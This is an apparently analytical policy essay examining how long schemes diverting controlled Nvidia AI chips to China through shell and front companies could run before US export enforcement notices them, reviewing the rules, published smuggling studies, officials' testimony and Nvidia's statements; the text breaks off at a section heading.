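# Long-Running Evasion of AI Chip Export Controls: How Feasible It Is and How It Could Be Noticed

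## The controls, and what it means for a scheme to go unnoticed

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Smugglers have still brought controlled chips into China, usually through a third country. Export officials call this diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared.

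People who study the controls disagree about how long a large diversion scheme can run before the authorities notice. In 2023 an export enforcement expert said it was feasible for a real cloud company, one that rents out computing power, to secretly send most of its AI chips to China, and that this could go unnoticed for years. Others expect the authorities to notice such a scheme because of its size. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from loose use of the word "unnoticed" and uncertainty about what the rules forbade at a given date.

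### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. These covered chips that matched or beat Nvidia's A100 in both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, as Grunewald and Aird explain in *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia could stay within the law by lowering either one, so it made the A800 and H800, versions of its two best chips with slower interconnects, for the Chinese market.

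BIS responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the rule kept the licence requirement for all of China and closed loopholes in the earlier rule. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too.

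A less well-known change made on the same date matters more for smuggling through third countries. Until November 2023, the licence requirement depended mainly on where the chips were going, but since then it has also depended on who is buying them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since that change, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Dubai.

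Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s. That is about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20 as well. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

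In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the "AI Diffusion Rule", which set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it remained in the regulations until November 2026.

The largest loosening came on January 15, 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China. To qualify for this review, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about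 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and qualifies. The newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not qualify.

An eligible chip still needs a licence, which comes with strict conditions. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay supply to US customers. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount US customers have received. A laboratory in the United States that is independent of all parties to the deal must test samples before the chips are exported, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

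Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. A trader in a third country who already holds H200s and wants to send them on to China still faces the presumption of denial. Partial legalisation therefore did not make existing smuggling routes lawful, even for the chips it covered.

It also did not produce much trade. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, in limited numbers and under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). As of December 2026, a Chinese company may in principle buy an H200 under licence but has little prospect of getting one from Nvidia, and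 it has no ordinary lawful way to import a faster chip from the United States.

### Where the offence begins

US rules cover three kinds of movement. If a company in California ships a server full of H100s to a customer in Malaysia, that is an export. If the customer sends the server on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, the shipping of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the customer sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. The rules extend to foreign products made with US technology, so they also cover chips that are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States.

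For years, BIS did not enforce a licence requirement for AI chips exported to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. A seller could ship thousands of H100s to a Malaysian cloud company without a licence, provided that the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know of a forbidden use or onward destination. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and imposed a licence requirement on those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies.

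Before that date, the first leg of a typical scheme looked exactly like honest trade on paper. If the seller had been deceived, it was honest trade, and the offence began only when the goods moved on. A seller who knew the true destination broke the law at once, because the rules treat goods passing through one country on the way to another as an export to the second. Officials had few records to examine. Without a licence application, BIS had no declared end user to vet in advance and no licence conditions to check afterwards, so the buyer had to satisfy only the seller's sales and compliance staff. If a server went straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia, American customs did not even have an export filing.

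Smugglers can satisfy them with two kinds of company. A shell company has no real business and exists to place orders or move money. A front company has some real business, which hides another activity. Grunewald and Aird describe a scenario for each. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries and place small orders with distributors. In the second, they set up working cloud providers, which buy in bulk directly from Nvidia or from server manufacturers that use its chips, and then move a large fraction of the chips to China.

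Officials who visit a shell company may find only a rented desk. At a front company, they find a data centre with staff, customers and running servers, and they have to work out whether it holds as many chips as the company bought.

### Renting is not smuggling

A Chinese company can get computing power without owning chips by renting machines in a foreign data centre and using them over the internet. US export rules allowed this for most of the period since 2022. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In April 2026, Epoch AI still described such rental as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on certain end uses and to sanctions screening, and excluded it from its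 estimate of smuggling.

Whether a deal needed a US export licence could depend on whether the Chinese customer rented the chips or bought them. A Singaporean company that owned a hall of H100s in Malaysia could generally rent all of it to a Chinese technology group without breaking any US export rule. From November 2023 onwards, the seller needed a licence if the group bought the same chips for the same hall.

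BIS has now narrowed this freedom by requiring licences where data centres supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So the most anyone can safely say is that these earlier arrangements were "generally lawful".

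A cloud company in Southeast Asia that has Chinese investors and mostly Chinese customers, and buys a lot of Nvidia hardware, may be running a lawful rental business or may be a front. Investigators cannot tell which from the Chinese customers alone, and a dishonest company can point to those customers to explain much that would otherwise look odd.

### Who enforces the rules, and how cases start

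BIS has its own special agents. It can fine companies, cut them off from US goods, and tell an exporter to hold a shipment. Its officers abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm who has an exported item and how they are using it, but there are few officers for the number of buyers. Homeland Security Investigations pursues smuggling more broadly and works with the customs officers who can open containers at the border. The Federal Bureau of Investigation joins some cases. Only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes, and its lawyers must be ready to prove to a jury that the accused knew what they were doing.

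American agents need help from local authorities abroad because they cannot search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a director in Singapore themselves. An end-use check also requires at least the tolerance of the host government. Local police enforce local law, which may not prohibit sending a US-controlled chip to China. The police may therefore need to find a different offence, such as a false statement to a supplier or to customs.

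Cases tend to start when somebody brings these agencies information. A competitor complains about a rival's prices, or a distributor or employee reports an order that makes no sense. Companies sometimes disclose their own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. Intelligence agencies pass on what they have learned, and officials find leads in the news. Licence applications are another regular source, but they provided few leads on chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore while exporters did not have to apply. BIS therefore depended unusually heavily on sellers and reporters for information about those routes.

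### Four meanings of "found"

People use "found", "caught" and "noticed" for several different stages of a case, so it helps to separate four. *Official suspicion* begins when someone in an enforcement agency first has reason to doubt a buyer or a shipment. A *formal inquiry* begins when the agency opens a case and starts to demand records or request inspections. *Shipments stopped* is when chips stop flowing, whether because officials intervened, the supplier backed out or the smugglers gave up. A *public charge* is when everyone else learns of the case.

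These can be far apart. In an invented example, a front company sends 1,000 chips to China every month until someone stops it.

| Month | Event | Stage | Chips sent to China so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First illegal re-export | – | 0 |
| 12 | A BIS analyst reads a tip and doubts the company | Official suspicion | 12,000 |
| 20 | BIS opens a case and demands sales records | Formal inquiry | 20,000 |
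| 30 | BIS tells the supplier to hold deliveries, and the flow ends | Shipments stopped | 30,000 |
| 48 | Prosecutors unseal an indictment | Public charge | 30,000 |

The scheme stayed hidden from BIS for one year and from newspaper readers for four, so either figure could be a correct answer to how long it went unnoticed.

The analysis below relies mainly on two intervals. *Time to notice* runs from a scheme's first illegal shipment to the first official suspicion of it, and *time to stop* runs from that suspicion to the end of shipments. In this example they last 12 and 18 months, so the scheme runs for 30 months and ships 60 per cent of its chips after officials first suspect the company. If BIS halved the time to notice, the scheme would move 24,000 chips. If BIS halved the time to stop instead, it would move 21,000. Halving the time to notice would prevent more shipments if that interval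 were the longer one, so it matters which is longer in real cases. Read strictly, the expert's claim that a scheme could go unnoticed for years is only about time to notice.

These stages can happen in a different order. A cautious manufacturer may cut off a customer before any official knows of the scheme, and a journalist may publish before BIS has opened an investigation. Investigators may also let a known scheme run for a while to learn who is behind it, so a delay in stopping it does not necessarily mean they failed to notice it.

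The public record almost never shows when an official first suspected a scheme, which is the date that matters most here. Outsiders usually learn the date of a charge, and sometimes the date of a hold or an inspection. Epoch AI points to the case of employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting servers to China. A long time passed between the BIS hold on shipments to the buyer and the indictment that made the allegations public. Dating suspicion from the first known official act therefore tends to overstate how long a scheme took to be noticed. Dating the start of a scheme from the charged shipments can understate it, because prosecutors charge the shipments they can prove and the scheme may have begun well before the earliest of them.

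## The view that a scheme could run for years unnoticed

Grunewald and Aird's 2023 study includes a one-sentence remark in a footnote from an expert who said a cloud company could divert chips for years without anyone noticing. The expert was responding to a scheme that Grunewald and Aird had already worked out in some detail, so the argument that it could last for years rests more on their reasoning than on the expert's reply.

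Grunewald and Aird asked how many AI chips would get through in 2025 if people with ties to the Chinese state, or at least its tacit approval, set out to smuggle them in bulk. They assumed that BIS would have about the same resources as in 2023 and that the US government would introduce no new measures aimed at chip smuggling. They accepted that these assumptions made smuggling look more successful than they expected it to be. They defined a large flow as 25,000 advanced chips a year. By one estimate, OpenAI had used about that many to train GPT-4, and Grunewald and Aird thought that number would keep at least one Chinese AI laboratory supplied. For 2023, they guessed that smugglers would bring in a few hundred.

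### Two ways to stay out of sight

In the shell-company scenario, smugglers register many paper companies across several Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and each buys about 100 chips a year from a local distributor. No distributor receives a large order, and imports don't rise strikingly in any country. BIS might well find one of these companies, but it rarely opened investigations without obvious red flags, and the smugglers could keep the scheme running by replacing any company they lost.

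In the cloud scenario, only about two fronts operate at any time, in countries such as Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam. Each buys about 8,000 chips a year from Nvidia or a server maker. Grunewald and Aird argued that such orders would not look odd, because a leading AI laboratory used tens of thousands of chips and small cloud start-ups were buying hardware to serve such laboratories. Even an inspection might not expose a front, because each one runs a working data centre.

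BIS was also unlikely to send an inspector. In 2023 it had nine export control officers abroad. The officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, and handled every kind of controlled product.

Grunewald and Aird estimate that a cloud front would add $580, or 1.6 per cent, to the price of an H100, compared with $4,700, or 14 per cent, in the shell-company scenario. Running a front might cost $2.4 million a year, but that would be spread over thousands of chips. These are break-even figures, and real smugglers would charge more. Still, a front with such low overheads would hardly need paying cloud customers, so it would be unlikely to run out of money before the authorities shut it down.

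The cloud scenario is vulnerable because it depends on so few companies. If BIS shut down one of two front companies, it would cut off half the supply. Grunewald and Aird conceded that the smugglers would depend to some extent on BIS not finding evidence.

### The arithmetic

Both estimates come from multiplying a handful of guesses.

| | Shell companies | Cloud fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers or fronts | 21 distributors today × 1.7 for growth × 60% that sell to a shell | 2 fronts |
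| Shell companies per distributor | 3 | – |
| Chips bought by each company per year | 100 | 8,000 |
| Share sent to China | 100% | 80% |
| Share that arrives | 98% | 98% |
| Product of these figures | about 6,300 | about 12,500 |
| Published estimate for 2025 | 1,500 | 14,000 |
| Published 95% interval | 10 to 190,000 | 900 to 210,000 |
| Published chance of exceeding 25,000 | 13% | 33% |

For the cloud scenario, 2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 comes to about 12,500. The published figure is higher because 2 and 8,000 are rounded. Grunewald and Aird gave ranges of 0.4 to 14 for the average number of fronts and 1,000 to 60,000 for the chips each one buys. When the top of a range is many times the bottom, the natural midpoint is the square root of the two multiplied together, which here gives 2.4 fronts and 7,700 chips. Replacing 2 and 8,000 with those values raises the result to about 14,400.

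For shell companies, the same method gives about 6,900 chips, more than four times the published 1,500. Rounding does not account for this gap, and the printed study does not explain it. The study's appendix on calculations covers only costs, and the model of quantities is in a separate code notebook.

If the inputs vary independently and follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve, the stated ranges imply a total between about 240 and 200,000 chips. The published interval has a similar top, 190,000, but its bottom is only 10. The simulation may therefore have included some way for the scheme to almost fail that the printed averages do not show. It may, for instance, have let the 60 per cent success rate with distributors vary widely. Whatever the reason, the central figure for shell companies is uncertain by a factor of four even if every assumption is right.

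The assumptions are also uncertain, as Grunewald and Aird acknowledged. Nobody had counted cloud fronts, for example. Their overall estimate for 2025, which allowed for other routes and for errors in the model, was 5,500 chips, with a 95 per cent interval of 150 to 200,000. They put the chance of exceeding 25,000 at about 20 per cent. The overall estimate is well below their figure for the cloud scenario alone, partly because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a follow-up from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treated simulations of the same two routes mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

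The claim that a scheme could last for years is a separate judgement that the chip estimates don't support, because the model doesn't measure how long a scheme lasts. It includes seized chips in the 2 per cent that never arrive, but leaves out the possibility that a seizure leads agents back to the company that sent them. It accounts for closures only in its guess about how many fronts are running on average.

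### Half a decade of what?

Grunewald and Aird expected that either scheme could plausibly run for five years or longer, and that smugglers could plausibly replace it with something equally effective once the authorities shut it down.

In this judgement, the smuggling method lasts for half a decade, though individual companies may come and go. In the shell-company scenario, the smugglers change companies to avoid suspicion, and in the cloud scenario, the average of two fronts already accounts for some being caught. The judgement could therefore be right even if BIS noticed every company within 18 months.

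As a claim about the method, the view has held up fairly well so far. In September 2026, almost four years after the first controls, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China and that shipment through Southeast Asia was one of the active routes. This is evidence that the method endures, but it doesn't show how long any one company lasts.

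Grunewald and Aird wrote that they had described the cloud scheme to an export enforcement expert, who said that it sounded feasible and "could go on for years unnoticed". It is unclear whether the expert meant the whole scheme or one front company within it, though the remark sounds closer to a claim about a single company.

This testimony is weak evidence. It comes from one unnamed expert and is recorded only in a sentence written by someone else. Readers cannot tell where the expert had worked, whether they had handled chip cases, or what they meant by "years". The expert was also responding to a story about a scheme designed to be hard to detect, not examining an actual company, and asking someone whether such a story sounds feasible encourages them to say yes.

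I would not throw it out, though.

Someone who knows how export cases begin can judge whether anything in the scenario would trigger one, and this person evidently saw nothing that would do so quickly. The claim that a scheme could run for years is also modest, because a single scheme that lasted that long would prove it. But the remark gives no estimate of how often schemes do, and it was made when a seller needed no licence to supply a cloud company in Malaysia or Thailand.

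Some simple arithmetic shows what a run of years requires. Suppose that a scheme faces the same chance of arousing official suspicion every month.

| Monthly chance of suspicion | Chance of lasting 3 years unnoticed | Chance of lasting 5 years unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 55% |
| 2% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

A scheme is likely to run for years unnoticed only if its risk of being noticed is around 1 or 2 per cent a month. At 5 per cent a month, most schemes are noticed within about a year, but roughly one in six still goes unnoticed for three years. If enough people are smuggling, a few schemes will run for years through luck alone.

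### Suspecting a flow and finding a company

Grunewald and Aird also made a forecast that seems to count against this view. If smuggling exceeded 25,000 advanced chips a year, they saw perhaps a 70 per cent chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of it first doing so. They gave two reasons, which they called weak: news of smuggling tends to leak to reporters, and the US government has classified intelligence.

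This forecast is about the total flow into China, while the expert was talking about a single scheme. An analyst who learns that Chinese resellers are offering H100s by the hundred knows that chips are getting through, but can't tell from the offers which of the many buyers in Southeast Asia supplied them. BIS can be sure that smuggling is happening and still have no reason to suspect a particular cloud company. In 2023 it had no list of who owned the exported chips, which is why Grunewald and Aird proposed a registry.

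The size of the threshold also matters. On their central figures, one front gets about 6,300 chips a year into China, so reaching 25,000 would take four fronts. The two fronts in the scenario move half that amount. If their traffic grew by 30 per cent a year, the rate at which CNAS said the AI chip market was likely to expand, it would pass 25,000 only in the fourth year. Under the 70 per cent forecast, BIS would then have another year to suspect anything. If these fronts were the only smugglers, their scheme could run unsuspected for four or five years without contradicting the forecast.

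Others were also smuggling chips. Grunewald and a different co-author later estimated that the flow of smuggled chips in 2024 was several times the threshold. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, was asked at a congressional hearing in February 2026 whether chip smuggling was happening and replied, "Simply put, yes", according to Lokmat Times. His answer fits the 70 per cent forecast, though it does not show when BIS first became suspicious.

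General suspicion should also make individual companies easier to find. Grunewald and Aird expected BIS to respond by moving staff onto chip cases and warning exporters and foreign governments, then examining particular transactions and visiting data centres. A front that started in 2023, when few officials were looking for one, was more likely to run for years than one that started in 2026.

### When disguises add up

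*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a 2024 report by Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers a different argument that schemes could last for years. Harithas divided smuggling into four stages, from the first purchase to transshipment through other countries, and identified 11 tactics that smugglers might use. He argued that officials could probably detect most of these tactics individually, but that the chance of evasion compounds when smugglers combine several and adjust them at each stop. He concluded that evasion was probably more common than people suspected.

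Whether more disguises help a smuggler depends on whether an investigator must see through all of them or just one. Suppose a shipment has two disguises, one hiding the real buyer and the other hiding what is in the crates, and an official has an even chance of seeing through each, independently of the other. The official has a 25 per cent chance of seeing through both, and so understanding the whole scheme, but a 75 per cent chance of seeing through at least one, which may be enough to raise suspicion.

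Extra layers of disguise can make a scheme harder to prove while giving officials more chances to notice that something is wrong. Harithas's argument applies best to the time between first suspicion and the end of shipments, when investigators have to trace goods and money through several companies and countries. It applies less to the time before anyone is suspicious, unless each disguise is so good that officials almost never see through it.

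Grunewald and Fist (2025) wrote in a CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, that smugglers can set up a shell company in hours or days, while uncovering its illicit activities can take years of investigation. Grunewald and Aird made nearly the same point in 2023, citing a 2022 CSIS report. An investigation normally begins because somebody is already suspicious. If it takes years, the response is slow, but the company may have gone unnoticed for only a few months before the investigation began.

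### Precedent, profit and the shortage of witnesses

Grunewald and Fist had more evidence in 2025 than the earlier study had in 2023. They argue partly from precedent, describing a long Chinese record of acquiring controlled American technology that has led to few criminal or civil penalties. They also cite shipments of ordinary US chips from China and Hong Kong to Russia, which rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022 despite sanctions.

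An older Russian case is better evidence of how long a scheme can last. According to a Reuters investigation that Grunewald and Aird cite, one network sent more than $65 million worth of sensitive American chips to firms with ties to Russia's armed forces from 2008 to 2014. A smuggling network can evidently operate for six years, but those dates do not show when American officials first suspected it. The comparison with AI chips is also loose, because many manufacturers made the chips that Russia wanted, whereas almost all advanced AI chips come from Nvidia, which takes part in most large sales.

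The rest of the case is about the incentives to smuggle. Of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist judged the best banned chip to be about seven times as powerful for training as the best one China could then import legally. They estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million for all its export enforcement in 2024.

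Profits on that scale explain why people keep trying and why new smugglers replace those who are caught. They do not make any particular scheme harder to notice, and may make schemes easier to notice by drawing in careless people. Grunewald told The Wire China in 2026 that he understood quite a lot of smugglers to be opportunists, such as owners of legitimate trading companies who realise how much they can earn by reselling chips. Their schemes may come to light much sooner than those in the 2023 study, which were run by patient organisers with state backing.

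The most relevant point in Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper about how long a scheme could go unnoticed is that hardly anyone is in a position to see the chips go missing. Chip companies have the best sales data, but the law gives them little reason to find out where their products end up, because a company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit what it can investigate inside China.

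Outside researchers face a similar problem. They learned a lot about chips reaching Russia because investigators could examine parts from Russian weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had captured. Nobody is recovering servers from Chinese data centres, and people in China who help foreign investigators risk punishment. Grunewald and Fist concluded that the lack of detailed evidence of large-scale smuggling did not prove there was none.

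This is a good reason to doubt that officials will notice quickly. But a lack of evidence can never refute the argument, so it needs other support. Some comes from comparing places where the authorities have more and less visibility. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird thought shell companies inside the United States would be a poor route for smugglers, because American customs, chip companies and BIS could check a domestic buyer more easily.

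The recent case of Alan Hao Hsu fits that expectation. Hsu, a Texas businessman who has pleaded guilty, used a Houston shell company to buy Nvidia chips for Chinese customers. The Wire China reported that he made his first purchase in October 2024 and that BIS agents detained one of his shipments in Atlanta the following February. Officials were suspicious within about four months, although the scheme continued by another route until May. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, remarked that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme ran through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. The case suggests that a scheme's location affects how long it lasts, though one quick detection in the United States cannot show how slow detection is abroad.

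### What enforcement officials have said

The anonymous expert's view matters more because no one who has run export enforcement has said publicly how long these schemes last. Officials' comments about smuggling in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about what BIS lacks.

The fullest statement is in Peters's (2026) written testimony for the February hearing, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. He told Congress that the growing volume and complexity of illicit trade "plainly outpace our current resources", and that violators were exploiting his office's small numbers by diverting more goods and hiding behind increasingly complex international networks. This supports two premises of the case for long-running schemes: that enforcement is thinly staffed and that violators use layered disguises. He does not estimate how long a scheme typically runs before his agents notice it.

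Peters was also asking for money and tougher penalties, which gave him a reason to stress how much his office was missing. He also reported successes, including recent arrests and indictments over AI chips in Texas and Florida. His office had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, he said, and Congress had recently provided more.

Matt Axelrod, who held the same post before moving to the law firm Gibson Dunn, also stressed staffing. In April 2026 he said that "more agents means more investigations," and that more investigations lead to more enforcement actions (Gibson Dunn, *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree*, 2026). If he is right, the current hiring should shorten future schemes, and a 2023 judgement about an understaffed agency would become less reliable as the new agents start work.

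Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official who worked on export administration rather than enforcement, put more weight on information. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025), he said BIS could benefit from knowing more about controlled goods as they leave third countries. He also thought the chip controls had slowed China's production of the most advanced chips.

All three men think BIS could catch more with more support, but they emphasise different shortages, and the difference affects how long a scheme goes unnoticed. Extra agents would mainly shorten the time between suspicion and action, because they could follow up tips that would otherwise wait. Peters wants higher penalties to deter people from starting a scheme. The data Borman says is missing would show when servers leave Malaysia or Singapore for China. Without it, even a larger staff would still depend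 on tips to learn of those shipments.

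## Two rival views: size gives a scheme away, or suspicion comes early and action late

People who doubt that a large scheme would go unnoticed for years give two different reasons. Nvidia and the White House argued through 2025 that AI hardware is too bulky to disappear unnoticed. Several analysts and members of Congress say that someone in government often has doubts about a buyer early on, but the government acts slowly and the buyer keeps getting chips.

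### Counting two-ton racks

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a preliminary agreement to sell the United Arab Emirates very large numbers of AI chips. Lennart Heim estimated that the planned campus in Abu Dhabi could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s. Critics feared that some of the chips would end up in China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that a modern AI supercomputer is eight feet tall and weighs two tons. He said in a statement, reproduced in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks" to check on the chips.

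He repeated the point in June, when he told an Amazon conference that racks "don't walk out doors", as Alper reported in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (2025). In July he complained that smuggling stories made people imagine diamonds in a briefcase, and said the goods were really "mainframe computers" that inspectors could easily track, according to Combs's *Do we have to alienate everybody?* (2025).

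Sacks claimed both that the hardware is hard to move secretly and that it is easy to check. The first claim is weaker than it sounds. The racks he described weigh two tons and hold 72 chips each. In Grunewald and Aird's cloud scenario, a front company buys 8,000 chips a year and sends 6,400 of them to China, which would fill about 89 racks weighing some 180 tons. Two large cargo planes could carry that much, and it is a tiny amount of freight for a country like Malaysia or Singapore. Smugglers also don't have to move whole racks, since H100s mostly came in far lighter servers of eight chips.

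His claim about checking is better. An inspector who knew that the front company had bought 8,000 chips should find only about 1,600 there. Its managers would have to account for the rest, and a busy data centre with real customers would not help them. Grunewald and Aird feared that an inspection would miss such a front. It would if the inspector only checked that a data centre existed, but probably not if he compared serial numbers with sales records.

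Counting racks falls somewhere in between, because a rack is a cabinet whose valuable parts can be removed. The *ChinaTalk* article made this objection to Sacks, and added that a count shows only what was there on the day of the visit. It also argued that Chinese companies were more likely to use the chips remotely than to take them away, and no count would reveal remote use.

Sacks was also talking about sites covered by the Emirati deal, which was supposed to include a security agreement giving American auditors a right to enter and a list of what to look for. A cloud company in Thailand that bought its servers without a licence in 2024 had accepted no such terms. His argument applies to the 2023 scenario only if someone decides to visit that company and gets permission to enter.

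### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than Sacks. He told Bloomberg in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Droulers reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia CEO dismisses AI chip diversion claims* (2025), Huang pointed out that the company's newest racks weigh nearly two tons and ship as complete units, and said that customers and governments watched the rules closely.

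Nvidia was blunter with Anthropic, an AI developer that wanted tighter controls and had written about smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia called these accounts "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported. But the accounts were about people carrying a few chips at a time, so the weight of a complete rack is irrelevant to them.

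In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had illegally entered China. Nvidia shifted from addressing whether smuggling happened to addressing whether it was worth doing. Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's statement that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Data centres need service and support, and Nvidia does not support unauthorised products. Huang was still calling smuggled chips a "dead end" in June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

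In a large cluster, parts fail all the time and software needs regular updates, so an owner who can't call the manufacturer will get less out of each chip. But this argument is about how much a smuggled chip is worth to its buyer, not whether anyone notices the smuggling. If lack of support made the chips nearly useless, few people would pay a premium for them. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office cites a US official who said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre inside China. If the official is right, somebody there can run a cluster of banned chips well enough to train a leading model. The claim comes from one official, and the letter contains no technical evidence for it.

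The value of a statement that there is no evidence also depends on who has looked and how hard. Nvidia had commercial reasons not to look hard, since proof of diversion would have strengthened the case for tighter limits on its sales. Gizmodo reported that in December 2025 the company said it had seen no substantiation of claims that smugglers had built "phantom data centers" to deceive it and then taken them apart. About three months later, prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) that the allegations include a deception involving warehouses full of fake products.

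### What Huang conceded in December 2026

Huang gave up the denial on December 1, 2026, when he answered questions under oath for 11 hours in a closed session with two House committees. According to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said that he had seen reports of chip smuggling, did not deny it, and called it a "complex problem". Members repeatedly asked him whether he stood by his 2025 statement, and he would not say.

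Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, described a clearer admission, saying Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, as Gioino reported in *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026). The two chairmen released the transcript on December 4. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they cite about two pages in which, by their account, Huang declines to repeat his denials and then accepts that there is evidence of smuggling. They also counted 138 uses of "I do not recall".

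Speaking publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over the earlier denials, he told her, "It was not a lie." In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he calls smuggling too complex for any company to stop alone and describes Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has deployed to help detect and prevent it.

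He did not accept that Nvidia had knowingly taken part. He testified that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them.

That defence is awkward for the argument from size. If Huang is right about what Nvidia believed, the company with the best sales data in the industry did not realise that any of its customers were diverting hardware he had described as too large to smuggle easily, so the hardware's size did not alert the seller. If Nvidia did have doubts about a customer and kept selling, size may have revealed the scheme, but nobody acted on it. Huang could also be right in a narrower sense, because some end buyers deal only with a server maker and never become Nvidia's customers. In that case the racks were just as heavy, but Nvidia was not in a position to see where they went.

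A weaker version of the size argument still holds. Evidence that smuggling happens does not prove that large schemes last, and someone did eventually notice the ones that prosecutors have charged. Nvidia now seems to trust checks on its customers more than the weight of its hardware to prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that during 2026 the company drew up a whitelist of approved buyers and sent staff to look at customers' data centres.

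### Early doubts, late action

No single author has made the full case that officials suspect schemes early but stop them late. Different people have argued parts of it, in complaints about information, money, law and political will.

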